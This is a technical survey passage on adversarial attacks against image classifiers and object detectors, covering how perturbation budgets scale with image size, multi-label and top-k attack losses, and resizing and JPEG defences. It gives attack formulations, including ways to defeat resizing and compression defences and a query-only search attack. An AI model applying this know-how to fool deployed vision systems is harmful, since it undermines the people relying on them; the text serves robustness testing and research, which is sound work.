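An L2 budget of 2 is a common choice for classifiers at 224 by 224 pixels. Spread evenly over a detector input of 800 by 1333 pixels, it allows a change of less than a third of one step per value, which rounding to whole pixel values would remove. The larger image needs a budget of 6.9 to allow the same change per value as a budget of 2 at 300 by 300.

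But an attacker doesn't have to spread an L2 budget evenly. If each changed color value moves by 8/255, a budget of 2 covers about 4,000 values, or a square of roughly 37 by 37 pixels, whatever the size of the image. In a 300 by 300 photograph, that square could cover a small dog. If software enlarges the photograph to 800 by 800, the dog is about 99 pixels wide, and the budget covers only a seventh of it. An attacker can therefore do more damage to small objects than an even spread would allow, and the effect of the budget depends on the image size at which the tester applies it.

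Patch sizes also need converting when input sizes differ. Chow and colleagues mention patches of 40 by 40 pixels. One such patch covers 0.9% of a 416 by 416 input but only 0.2% of a 1067 by 800 input. Stating the patch size as a share of the image or the object avoids this problem.

Mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes, already accounts for the number of values d, because it equals the squared L2 norm divided by d. Its square root is the typical change per value. Two attacks with the same MSE on images of different sizes therefore have different L2 norms.

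### Why larger images might be easier to attack

A larger image gives an attacker more values to change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues examined what this does to the loss. For a small perturbation, the loss grows by about

ΔL ≈ ε · ‖∇L‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p is the norm of the budget and q is the norm used to measure the gradient. For an L-infinity budget, q is 1, so the damage depends on the sum of the absolute gradient values. For an L2 budget, q is 2.

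They illustrate the effect of image size with a single neuron connected to every input value. Standard practice sets the neuron's starting weights at random with a variance of 1/d, which keeps its output at a similar scale for any number of inputs. A typical weight is then about 1/√d. An L-infinity attack shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight, and the d small effects add up to

ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

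With ε = 1/255, this comes to about 1.5 for a 224 by 224 image and 7.0 for an 800 by 1333 image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same square-root growth for a wide range of untrained deep networks, including convolutional ones. They also found it in trained networks, including adversarially trained ones, but the dependence on size weakened and eventually disappeared as they increased the penalty on large gradients.

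The L2 norm of the same neuron's weights is about 1 for any d, so a fixed L2 budget does the same damage at every image size. The square-root growth appears only if the budget grows with the image, as in the conversion formula. Whether larger images are easier to attack therefore depends on what the tester holds constant.

Shafahi and colleagues (2019) took a different approach and looked at the images rather than the network. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate their bound. Take all possible images with values from 0 to 1, and a classifier that assigns less than half of this space to a given class. For an image x from that class, with probability at least

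1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either gets x wrong already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε. U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the space of images, and a class spread evenly over the whole space would have a density of 1. For such a class, at 224 by 224 pixels, an average change of 1/255 per value makes ε about 1.5, and the bound exceeds 0.999.

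The bound is useful only if U stays small as images grow, which it does not for photographs. Photographs of pizza fill a tiny part of the space of all possible images, most of which looks like noise, so their density there is enormous. To estimate the size of that part, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies most. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λd), so a larger λ means that the class occupies a smaller share of the space. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96.

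With these values, the bound guarantees something only if π times the MSE exceeds λ. The typical MSE of a successful attack in their experiments was 10⁻⁴ or less, so π times the MSE was at most about 0.0003, while the smallest λ for any class was 0.66. The bound is therefore negative and gives no information about such images. The estimate of λ is rough, because the researchers had to generate many altered copies of each photograph to have enough data, but the gap is a factor of more than 2,000. This argument therefore cannot rule out robust classifiers, though that does not prove they exist.

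### Experiments with classifiers at several sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured the effect of size directly. They shrank the same photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, which changes the number of values but not the subject. Earlier comparisons often used different datasets for different sizes. Their three datasets had one label per image:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
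- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images from 10 image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

They combined four network designs with four ways of training or defending them: standard training, JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training. With four image sizes and three datasets, this gave 192 trained networks, each trained and tested at one size. The attack was a form of PGD that stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. For each network, they reported the MSE at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images that the network had classified correctly.

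As image size rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE needed to fool the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues concluded that larger images are easier to attack. The next table converts their results for adversarially trained ResNet-50 into the typical change per value and the L2 norm.

| Side in pixels | Food-30: change per value | Food-30: L2 norm | ResynthDB: change per value | ResynthDB: L2 norm |
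|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5/255 | 2.0 | 1.83/255 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 3.1/255 | 2.7 | 0.73/255 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 2.4/255 | 4.1 | 0.25/255 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 1.9/255 | 5.2 | 0.12/255 | 0.32 |

On Food-30, the change per value fell by more than half while the L2 norm more than doubled, so the larger images were easier to attack by the first measure and harder by the second. On ResynthDB, both measures fell, so the larger images were easier to attack either way. The square-root rule predicts a result between these two, with the change per value falling by a factor of 6.25 and the L2 norm staying constant. The kind of task evidently matters as well. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that size has a stronger effect where a classifier relies on weak cues, and the traces an image generator leaves are probably weaker cues than the appearance of a dish.

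The smallest perturbations in the table might be lost when the images are saved as files. A typical change of 0.12/255 requires fractional pixel values, unless the attack changes only about 1.4% of the values by one full step. These images would probably be harder to attack in a test that includes rounding.

Targeted attacks, which force one chosen wrong class, needed a moderately larger change than untargeted ones. Averaged over target classes, their MSE on Food-30 was 3.6 times that of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. On ResynthDB the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9. The paper also proves that the relative increase in the change needed to reach a chosen target vanishes as images grow, but the proof assumes the same bounded density that the measurements contradict. It also assumes that each answer occupies at least a fixed share V₀ of the image space, and the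 extra L2 distance it allows for grows with √(ln(1/V₀)/π). This term is 0.86 for ten classes of equal size. For the 2^80 possible answers of a multi-label classifier with 80 labels, it would be at least 4.2, so by this argument forcing an exact set of labels takes a larger change than forcing one class.

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested several small datasets with images at half, normal and double size. With the same L-infinity budget at every size, the smallest handwritten digits (14 by 14 pixels) were almost always the hardest to attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small colour photographs, classifiers were more robust at the normal size of 32 by 32 than at 16 by 16 or 64 by 64. They suggest that shrinking the photographs removed features the classifier needed, while enlarging them gave the attacker more freedom.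 Their ImageNet results without a defence are uninformative, because the attacks reduced accuracy to 3.1% or less at every size.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found the opposite trend in ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 224 by 224 pixels with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Increasing the image size at test time improved accuracy under attack, which they call surprising because a fixed L-infinity budget gives the attacker more power on a larger image.

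The choice of norm explains part of the disagreement between studies. Measured as a change per value, the larger Food-30 images are more vulnerable, and measured by the L2 norm they are less so. But this doesn't explain the result of Singh and colleagues, since an L-infinity budget also limits the change per value. At least three other differences may contribute:

- Accuracy under attack combines two effects. It equals the accuracy on clean images multiplied by the share of correct answers that survive the attack. If a larger image raises clean accuracy from 72% to 76% and the attack success rate from 30% to 32%, accuracy under attack still rises, from 50.4% to 51.7%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also observed that larger images could keep higher overall accuracy when the perturbations were very small.
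- Singh and colleagues enlarged the images for a network they had already trained. Going from 224 to 256 pixels per side raises √d by only 14%, whereas going from 64 to 400 raises it by 525%.
- Strong adversarial training may weaken the effect of size, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found. Singh and colleagues trained on attacks with a fixed budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used attacks that stopped at the first mistake, which may have provided weaker training.

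### Detectors at several input sizes

Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 can both run at different input sizes without retraining. Chow and colleagues tested whether attacks on a detector still work when its input size changes. They computed perturbations at one size, resized the attacked images to several others, and measured mAP on VOC.

The next table shows the results for Faster R-CNN. TOG raises the detector's whole training loss. RAP targets the part of the network that proposes regions, and DAG pushes each proposed region towards a wrong class. UEA trains a separate network to produce the perturbations, always at 300 by 300 pixels, while the other three attacks worked at 600 by 600.

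| Attack | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| TOG, from 600 | 50.2 | 29.5 | 15.1 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| DAG, from 600 | 62.9 | 59.8 | 46.6 | 2.8 | 31.0 | 13.8 |
| RAP, from 600 | 58.5 | 54.3 | 57.0 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 50.1 |
| UEA, from 300 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 16.3 | 17.3 |

At the size for which an attacker computed them, TOG, DAG and RAP were about equally damaging. At other sizes they differed widely. RAP lost most of its effect even at 700 pixels, while TOG kept most of it when the images grew. UEA was the weakest of the four at 600 pixels, and Chow and colleagues attribute this to the enlargement from 300. (They list DAG's mAP at 600 as 2.84 in this comparison and as 3.56 elsewhere in the paper.)

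Shrinking an attacked image protected the detector more than enlarging it did, and YOLOv3 followed the same pattern. With the Darknet-53 backbone, its mAP at 416 by 416 was 83.4 on clean images and 0.56 under the TOG attack. Resizing the attacked images raised it to 25.3 at 352 by 352 and 12.2 at 480 by 480. Chow and colleagues explain that shrinking loses the fine details of the perturbation. Their numbers probably overstate how well the attacks survive in practice, because they resized with nearest-neighbour interpolation after finding that it preserved the perturbations better. Bilinear interpolation averages neighbouring values and would remove more of the perturbation.

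These tests measure how well a perturbation survives a change of size, not whether a detector is easier to attack at a larger size. Answering that would require a new attack at each size with the same budget. The paper's closest comparison is between the 300-pixel and 512-pixel versions of SSD, a one-stage detector. Under TOG with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), mAP fell from 76.1 to 0.86 for the smaller version and from 79.8 to 0.74 for the larger. Both scores are too close to zero to show which version is more robust. A useful comparison would need smaller budgets that leave both detectors partly working.

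None of the size experiments in this section used a multi-label classifier. To learn how size affects such a model, a tester has to run a new attack at each of several input sizes and report both the change per value and the L2 norm.

### Random resizing and JPEG compression as defences

Resizing can weaken an attack, so a defender might resize every incoming image to a random size. Results from Chow and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well this would work against an attacker who ignores the defence. If YOLOv3 ran at a size chosen at random from their five, its average mAP under TOG would be about 13, compared with 0.56 at a fixed size of 416. For Faster R-CNN, choosing among their six sizes would give an average of 18 under TOG and 46 under RAP, so a test with RAP alone would make the defence look much stronger than a test with TOG.

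An attacker who knows about the defence can optimise for many sizes at once:

maximise (1/K) · Σₖ L(Rₖ(x + δ), θ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Each Rₖ resizes the image to a different size that the defender might choose. At every step, the attacker computes K gradients, passes each one back through its own resize, and moves along their average. This favours changes that work at all sizes over fine patterns that work at only one. Each step takes K times as much computation, and the resulting perturbation may be weaker at any single size than one optimised for that size. All the attacks in the comparison by Chow and colleagues optimised for one size, so the averages above probably overstate the protection from random resizing.

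JPEG compression is another simple defence, and it is often applied unintentionally because cameras and websites store photographs in this format. It converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 numbers that describe patterns from coarse to fine, then rounds each number to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. If the step for a fine pattern is 10, a perturbation that adds 3 to a value of 0 disappears, because 3 rounds to 0. But rounding can also enlarge a change. A value of 4.9 rounds to 0 and a value of 5.1 rounds to 10, so an attacker who accounts for the rounding could turn a change of 0.2 into one of 10.

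Pan and Zufelt tested JPEG compression against attacks with L-infinity budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. With the defence on, accuracy under small-budget attacks was higher for larger images than for smaller ones. They suggest that compression destroys proportionally more of the useful detail in a small image. As the budget grew, accuracy fell faster for larger images. On ImageNet, accuracy for images of 224 by 224 pixels was very low at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. The paper does not describe attacks that differentiate through the compression, so its results show how JPEG performs against attackers who ignore it.

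In the same experiments, JPEG compression almost completely neutralised DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary to another class. Raising the budget made no difference because DeepFool stops at the boundary, where a slight change from compression can push the image back to the correct side. An attack meant to survive compression or resizing should continue past the first mistake until the wrong answer has a clear margin.

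Differentiating through JPEG directly gives the attacker little help, because JPEG rounds values and the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Attackers usually run the real compression when computing the output but treat it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite work by Athalye and colleagues (2018), who replaced missing gradients with approximations and broke all the leading defences that relied on hiding them. Any claim that JPEG protects a detector should therefore be tested against an attack of this kind. Winter and colleagues also describe compression as an incomplete defence that needs to be combined with others.

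Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared JPEG compression with adversarial training, using classifiers trained on compressed images. On Food-30 at 64 pixels, fooling a ResNet-50 on 90% of the images took a typical change per value of 0.9/255 without a defence, 1.1/255 with JPEG and 4.5/255 with adversarial training. At 400 pixels, it took 0.33/255 without a defence, 0.28/255 with JPEG and 1.9/255 with adversarial training. JPEG helped more on ResynthDB, where at 400 pixels it raised the required change for the same network from 0.06/255 to 0.16/255, still well below the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

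## Attacking a multi-label classifier

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works on any model whose gradient the attacker can compute, so the main choice in attacking a multi-label classifier is the loss. The attacker has to specify in the loss what should happen to every label, including the labels that should stay unchanged.

### Why a single-label loss is not enough

A targeted attack on a single-label classifier usually raises the probability of the target class. *JMA* notes that this is the best strategy for single-label models but not for multi-label ones. Raising one probability in a single-label classifier lowers the others, but a multi-label classifier scores each label separately, so raising the score for "bicycle" need not lower the score for "dog".

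Minimizing the Carlini and Wagner loss, another standard choice, closes the gap between the target's raw score and the highest raw score. On the street photograph from the first section, the classifier gave 0.97 to person, 0.91 to car, 0.62 to dog and 0.35 to bicycle. An attack that targets bicycle with this loss meets its objective once bicycle passes 0.97, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 may then return all four labels. In that case, an attacker who meant to replace the dog with a bicycle has added the bicycle label without removing the dog label.

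*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) compares two basic attacks. Let Ω be the set of labels to change, and let ℓᵢ be the error of label i against the answer the attacker wants. Both attacks limit the perturbation δ to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

MLA-α: minimise Σ ℓᵢ(x + δ) over the labels in Ω

MLA-β: minimise Σ ℓᵢ(x + δ) over the labels in Ω + Σ ℓᵢ(x + δ) over all other labels

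MLA-α ignores the labels outside Ω, so they may flip as a side effect. MLA-β penalises such flips, which leaves fewer perturbations to choose from. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) report in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* that the penalty's gradients often oppose those of the target labels, which weakens the attack.

### Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool for several labels

Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, divided the labels into those the attack must change, those it must preserve, and those it may either change or preserve. They then looked for the smallest perturbation that meets these requirements.

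Their ML-CW attack turns these conditions into penalties. Let tᵢ be +1 if the attacker wants label i to be present and −1 if not, and let τ be the decision threshold. The attack minimises

‖δ‖ + λ · Σ max(0, tᵢ · (τ − fᵢ(x + δ)))

over the labels in A and B. To replace the dog with a bicycle, the dog contributes 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12 to the sum and the bicycle 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. Person and car contribute nothing unless they fall below 0.5. The weight λ sets the balance between a small perturbation and a successful one. Song and colleagues tried ten values for each image, multiplying λ by ten after a failure and halving it after a success.

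ML-CW stops penalizing a label once its score crosses the threshold, so the score tends to end up just past it. Song and colleagues found that the scores of attacked labels clustered near 0.5. They also found that JPEG compression undid much of the attack's effect, though not always, especially when the perturbations were larger. To help the attack survive compression, a tester can replace τ with stricter values, such as 0.7 for labels to add and 0.3 for labels to hide.

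Their ML-DP attack extends DeepFool. It approximates every label's score by a straight line and computes the perturbation in one formula:

δ = P(PᵀP)⁻¹q

Each column of P is one label's gradient, and q contains each label's distance from its threshold. If the linear approximation holds, the result is the smallest change to the image, measured in the L2 norm, that places every label exactly on its threshold. Because the approximation fails further from the image, the attack repeats the calculation up to 20 times.

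The formula solves equations, although the attacker's conditions are inequalities. A person score of 0.97 that only needs to stay above 0.5 is still pulled down to 0.5, which wastes part of the perturbation. This probably contributes to the large perturbations that ML-DP produced, which Song and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of satisfying many linear conditions at once.

### Attacking the ranking of labels

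Some systems use only the order of the scores. Song and colleagues wrote two attacks for this case. If set C is empty, Rank I adds this penalty to ‖δ‖:

λ · max(0, max e^fᵢ − min e^fⱼ)

where i runs over the labels that should be absent and j over those that should be present. The penalty is zero when every wanted label outranks every unwanted one.

Rank I can therefore reach its goal without changing the image. Suppose three labels have scores of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99, and the attacker wants to hide the second. It already ranks below the third, so the penalty is zero on the clean image, although a threshold of 0.5 still accepts the label. Rank II also orders the labels within each group. Labels to hide must rank below those that were already absent, and labels to add must rank above those that were already present. In the example, the second label must rank below the first.

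Song and colleagues tested the attacks on VOC 2007 and VOC 2012 with Inception v3, a convolutional network that they retrained for 20 labels. Each test used 1,000 images for which the network got every label right before the attack. In one test, the attack had to remove one present label, add one absent label and preserve the other 18. In another, it had to invert all 20. The table shows the share of chosen labels that changed and, in brackets, the root mean square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. FGSM is the one-step attack described in the first section.

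| Attack | Swap two labels, VOC 2007 | Invert all, VOC 2007 | Invert all, VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.6% (5.9) | 5.8% (9.8) | 5.8% (9.8) |
| ML-DP | 28.6% (11.1) | 8.4% (19.2) | 8.8% (20.5) |
| ML-CW | 95.0% (2.4) | 45.0% (9.2) | 94.8% (10.0) |
| Rank I | 81.0% (3.2) | 15.5% (3.9) | 10.4% (2.9) |
| Rank II | 100% (5.2) | 12.4% (6.3) | 9.7% (4.8) |

The ranking attacks look weak at inverting all labels only because this table measures success by crossings of the 0.5 threshold. On VOC 2007, Rank II put about 93% of the label pairs in the attacker's intended order, compared with 86% for ML-CW. A tester should therefore choose an attack loss that matches the decision rule of the system under test.

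ML-CW inverted twice as many labels on VOC 2012 as on VOC 2007, although the two classifiers had nearly the same mean average precision on clean images (93.2 and 92.4). Song and colleagues do not explain the gap, but it suggests that results from one trained classifier may not hold for another of the same design.

Attacks on one named label gave clearer results. When the goal was to hide "person" and preserve the other 19 labels, ML-CW succeeded on 93% of 100 images with a typical change of 1.6 per value. Rank II succeeded on all 100 but needed a typical change of 5.2. Rank I succeeded on only 2%, for the reason given above.

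### MLA-LP and linear programming

ML-DP minimises the L2 norm and forces every label onto its threshold. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming*, kept the linear approximation but minimised the L-infinity norm and used inequalities. A linear program is a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints, and standard software can solve it exactly. Their attack, MLA-LP, works as follows:

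1. Choose the wanted answer for every label.
2. Run the classifier and compute each label's loss against that answer.
3. Compute the gradient of each label's loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Compute the loss that each label would have exactly at its threshold. The gap between this loss and the current one is the amount by which the label's loss must fall, or may rise.
5. Find the smallest z for which some perturbation keeps every change between −z and z and satisfies all the label constraints.
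6. Add the perturbation to the image and run the classifier again.

Liu and colleagues classify MLA-LP as an iterative attack, a type that repeats such a calculation from the altered image. Repeating it helps because the true scores do not change linearly with the image.

An example with two labels and a two-pixel image shows what the constraints do. A label counts as present when its score is at least 0. Label 1 has a score of 1 and a gradient of (3, 1), so its score rises by 3 per unit added to pixel 1 and by 1 per unit added to pixel 2. Label 2 has a score of 0.2 and a gradient of (2, 1). The attacker wants to hide label 1.

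If label 2 doesn't matter, the linear program has one label constraint:

1 + 3δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 0

Decreasing either pixel lowers the score of label 1, so the smallest perturbation decreases both by the same amount. With δ₁ = δ₂ = −0.25, the score of label 1 is 1 − 0.75 − 0.25 = 0. The score of label 2 falls to 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.55, so the attack removes label 2 as well.

If label 2 must stay, the program needs a further constraint:

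0.2 + 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0

The score of label 1 minus the score of label 2 is 0.8 + δ₁. Label 1 must end at or below 0 and label 2 at or above it, so this difference cannot be positive, and δ₁ must be −0.8 or lower. At δ₁ = −0.8, label 2 needs δ₂ ≥ 1.4 to stay present. The best solution is therefore (−0.8, 1.4), which puts both labels exactly at 0. The largest change is 1.4, or 5.6 times as much as before. (A score of exactly 0 still counts as present, so a real attack has to push label 1 slightly further.)

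Preserving label 2 requires such a large change because the gradients of the two labels point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the image had a third pixel with a gradient of 1 for label 1 and −1 for label 2, lowering it would help hide label 1 and preserve label 2, and the largest change needed would fall from 1.4 to 0.27. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of values, so it usually has many pixels that affect the labels differently, but fewer of them help as the number of labels to preserve grows.

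Zhou and colleagues report that MLA-LP was competitive with earlier attacks and produced much smaller distortions. Later tests confirmed the small distortions, but the attack flipped few labels. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, van Thiel ran MLA-LP on Query2Label, a transformer classifier trained on COCO, trying to invert all 80 labels. It flipped 12 on average, with a largest pixel change of 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 11/255. MI-FGSM, a momentum version of the iterative sign attack, flipped 46.5 labels within the same L-infinity budget. MLA-LP's linear approximation probably becomes inaccurate when the attack has to move many labels far from their starting scores.

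The program is also large, because a 448 by 448 pixel colour image has 602,112 values, each with an upper and a lower limit. Liu and colleagues ran MLA-LP on 200 images per dataset instead of up to 1,000 because they had limited computing resources.

### Attacks on the top k labels

A system that always returns k labels has no fixed threshold, so an attacker has to change the ranking. For its untargeted attack, *TkML-AP* starts from the loss

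max(0, highest score of a true label − score in rank k + 1)

The loss is zero when no true label remains in the top k. On the street photograph with k = 3, the highest score for a true label is 0.97 (person) and the fourth-highest score overall is 0.35 (bicycle), so the loss is 0.97 − 0.35 = 0.62.

This loss is hard to minimize with gradient descent because the label in rank k + 1 can change at every step. *TkML-AP* replaces the ranked score with an average over many labels, which gives a smoother upper bound on the loss. Each step then lowers the score of the top true label and raises the score of every label that trails it by more than a certain gap, which the attack adjusts as it runs.

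The targeted attack's loss is the sum of the k highest scores minus the sum of the target labels' scores. For example, with k = 3, if the three highest scores sum to 2.50 and the targets are bicycle (0.35), truck (0.20) and bench (0.05), the loss is 2.50 − 0.60 = 1.90. It reaches zero only when the targets have the three highest scores. An equivalent form of the loss penalises target labels that score below a cut-off and all other labels that score above it, and the attack updates the cut-off along with the perturbation.

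The experiments used 1,000 images each from VOC 2012 and COCO 2014. For k = 3, the untargeted attack succeeded on 99.6% of the VOC images and 100% of the COCO images. An adapted single-label attack, kFool, succeeded on 93.7% and 61.4%, and on COCO its perturbations were eleven times as large.

These rates are based on a looser rule than the paper's stated goal of removing every true label. An attack counts as successful when the classifier misses at least one true label and returns at least one false one. If the classifier returns person, car and bicycle for the street photograph, the attack has succeeded, although two of the three true labels remain. The published algorithm also stops as soon as it meets this rule. The paper gives the same formula for the targeted attack, where it would not check whether the classifier returned the target labels.

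The loose rule may partly explain why the attack often failed when the system returned more labels than the attacker expected. With perturbations computed for k = 3, the success rate fell to 26.5% on COCO and 3.6% on VOC when the classifier returned five labels, and to 3.9% and 0.3% when it returned ten. A true label that the attack moves to rank 4 reappears in a list of five. According to the paper, a successful attack also succeeds for every smaller k, but this holds only if all true labels leave the top k. A tester should compute the attack for the largest k the system might use and count the true labels that remain in the top k.

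The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on which labels it targets. For k = 10 on COCO, the attack in *TkML-AP* had a success rate of 99.8% when the targets were the wrong labels with the highest scores, 94.5% for random wrong labels and 73.1% for the wrong labels with the lowest scores. Its loss function helped most in the hardest case, where a version of Rank I reached only 59.0%.

*TkML-AP* also used 3,000 COCO photographs to compute a single perturbation for all images. For k = 3, this perturbation succeeded on 80.5% of 1,000 other COCO photographs. Such a universal perturbation has to be larger than one made for a single image, but an attacker can apply it to new photographs without further computation.

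### Attacks that leave the measures looking normal

The attacks described so far aim to cause obvious errors. *When Measures are Unreliable* instead looks for perturbations against top-k classifiers that common multi-label measures do not detect.

When an image has more true labels than the classifier returns, an attack can change the output without changing precision or recall. Suppose the true labels are person, car, dog, bicycle and bench, and the classifier returns person, car and dog. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.6. If an attack makes it return car, bicycle and bench, both values stay the same, although the classifier no longer returns person or dog. Averages over classes can also hide an attack on one label. If average precision for one class of 80 falls from 0.80 to zero, mean average precision falls by only one percentage point. Comparing each image's predicted labels before and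 after the attack reveals both changes.

Su, Wu and Zhu give attacks credit for partial success by scoring them with the Jaccard index, the number of labels shared by the target and predicted sets divided by the number of distinct labels across both. If the targets are bicycle, truck and bench, and the classifier returns bicycle, truck and person, the index is 2/4 = 0.5. The usual all-or-nothing measure would give this attack the same score as one that changed nothing.

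### Hiding all labels and showing many

Liu and colleagues credit the attack that hides every label to *Hiding All Labels for Multi-label Images* (2021), by Zhou and others. The attacker only has to push the scores of the labels present in an image below their thresholds, and COCO images contain 3.5 categories on average. Each label may be hard to remove, however, because classifiers tend to be confident about objects they recognise. In van Thiel's tests of two classifiers on COCO and NUS-WIDE, labels with higher confidence were harder to remove, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.54.

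A probability p corresponds to a raw score of ln(p / (1 − p)). If a classifier gives person a probability of 0.97 and bicycle 0.35, their raw scores are 3.5 and −0.6. With a decision threshold of 0.5, which is a raw score of 0, hiding the person label takes almost six times as large a shift in raw score as adding the bicycle label. A tester should therefore report the success rates for hidden and added labels separately.

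Making a classifier return many labels requires changing far more of its label decisions, but most of these are for labels with no matching object in the image. Liu and colleagues tested nine attacks with this goal on the classifiers ML-GCN, which learns which labels tend to occur together, and ML-LIW, which follows the design of Song and colleagues. The table shows how often, in percent, each attack made the classifiers return at least a given number of labels on COCO. FGM takes a single L2 step, BIM is PGD without a random start, and SLIDE is the sparse variant of PGD described in the second section.

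| Attack | ML-GCN, 3 labels | ML-GCN, 9 | ML-GCN, 33 | ML-GCN, all 80 | ML-LIW, 9 | ML-LIW, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.4 | 0 |
| FGM | 15.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| ML-DP | 9.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.6 | 0 |
| MLA-LP | 50.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 |
| SLIDE | 100 | 100 | 97.6 | 10.6 | 99.2 | 54.2 |
| BIM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 63.2 | 99.9 | 88.2 |
| PGD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68.3 | 99.9 | 88.1 |
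| MI-FGSM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| ML-CW | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

No attack made ML-LIW return all 80 labels, although ML-CW made it return 65 on every image. On the smaller VOC 2007 dataset, PGD made ML-GCN return all 20 labels on every image. PGD never did so with ML-LIW, but ML-CW did on 44.8% of the images.

The ranking of attacks partly reflects their settings. PGD and BIM took 40 steps of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they could change a pixel value by at most 0.08, or about 20/255. MI-FGSM took 40 steps of 0.01, which allows a change of up to 0.4, or 102/255, unless another limit applied. ML-CW has no fixed limit on the change. Liu and colleagues report no perturbation sizes, so the table shows which attacks can change many labels, but not which of them do so with the least visible change.

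### Spending a small budget on the right labels

van Thiel compared attacks under a fixed L-infinity budget and counted how many labels flipped in either direction. The usual cross-entropy loss wasted much of a small budget. On one COCO photograph, a budget of 0.02 (5/255) left 14 of the 80 labels with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, close to the threshold but without a change in the answer.

The gradient of the total loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the labels' logits, and each label's weight is the slope of the loss at its current logit. For a label the attacker wants to add, cross-entropy gives a weight of 1 − p, where p is the label's predicted probability. A label at p = 0.01 gets a weight of 0.99 and a label at p = 0.4 gets 0.6, so the label that is harder to add gets more weight. If the loss is 1 − p instead, the weight is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 for the first label and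 0.24 for the second.

van Thiel built two attacks on this observation, both based on MI-FGSM. SLAM blends the two losses according to how many labels the budget can be expected to flip. CLASS selects a limited number of labels before the attack begins, mainly those closest to the threshold. Both need a profile of the classifier, which the attacker obtains by running trial attacks at several budgets.

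The table gives the average number of labels flipped on COCO. ASL is a convolutional classifier. The CLASS column is for the version that uses only distance from the threshold.

| Classifier | Budget | Cross-entropy, all labels | SLAM | CLASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL | 0.26/255 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| ASL | 1.5/255 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| ASL | 7.9/255 | 79.8 | 79.7 | same as cross-entropy |
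| Query2Label | 1.5/255 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Query2Label | 6.1/255 | 29.1 | 32.1 | 30.9 |
| Query2Label | 30.9/255 | 70.7 | 69.2 | same as cross-entropy |

The largest gain, 131% for CLASS on ASL, occurred at a budget of about a quarter of one pixel step, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store. At 1.5/255, the gain on ASL was only 6%. Better targeting made more difference for a classifier that was harder to attack. On NUS-WIDE, SLAM raised the number of flips on Query2Label from 11.3 to 18.0 at a budget of about 6/255.

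ASL lost almost all its labels at the common budget of 8/255, while Query2Label kept about 31 of its 80 original answers at 12/255. Query2Label is still not robust, since an answer with about 49 wrong labels is useless. On a weak classifier, a test at 8/255 may not distinguish between attacks, because all of them flip nearly every label. A tester should choose several budgets, including some at which the attack flips only a few labels.

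### Attacks without access to the model

The attacks above all need gradients. Liu and colleagues describe an attack by Kong and colleagues (2022) that instead uses differential evolution, a search method that only needs the classifier's output. It works roughly as follows:

1. Create a set of random perturbations within the budget.
2. Run the classifier on each altered image and score how close the answer is to the goal.
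3. Make a new candidate by taking one perturbation and adding a scaled difference between two others. If a pixel changes by +4, +6 and −2 in the three perturbations and the scale is 0.5, the candidate's change is 4 + 0.5 × (6 + 2) = 8.
4. Mix the candidate with an existing perturbation, and keep whichever of the two scores better.
5. Repeat until the attack succeeds or the allowance of queries runs out.

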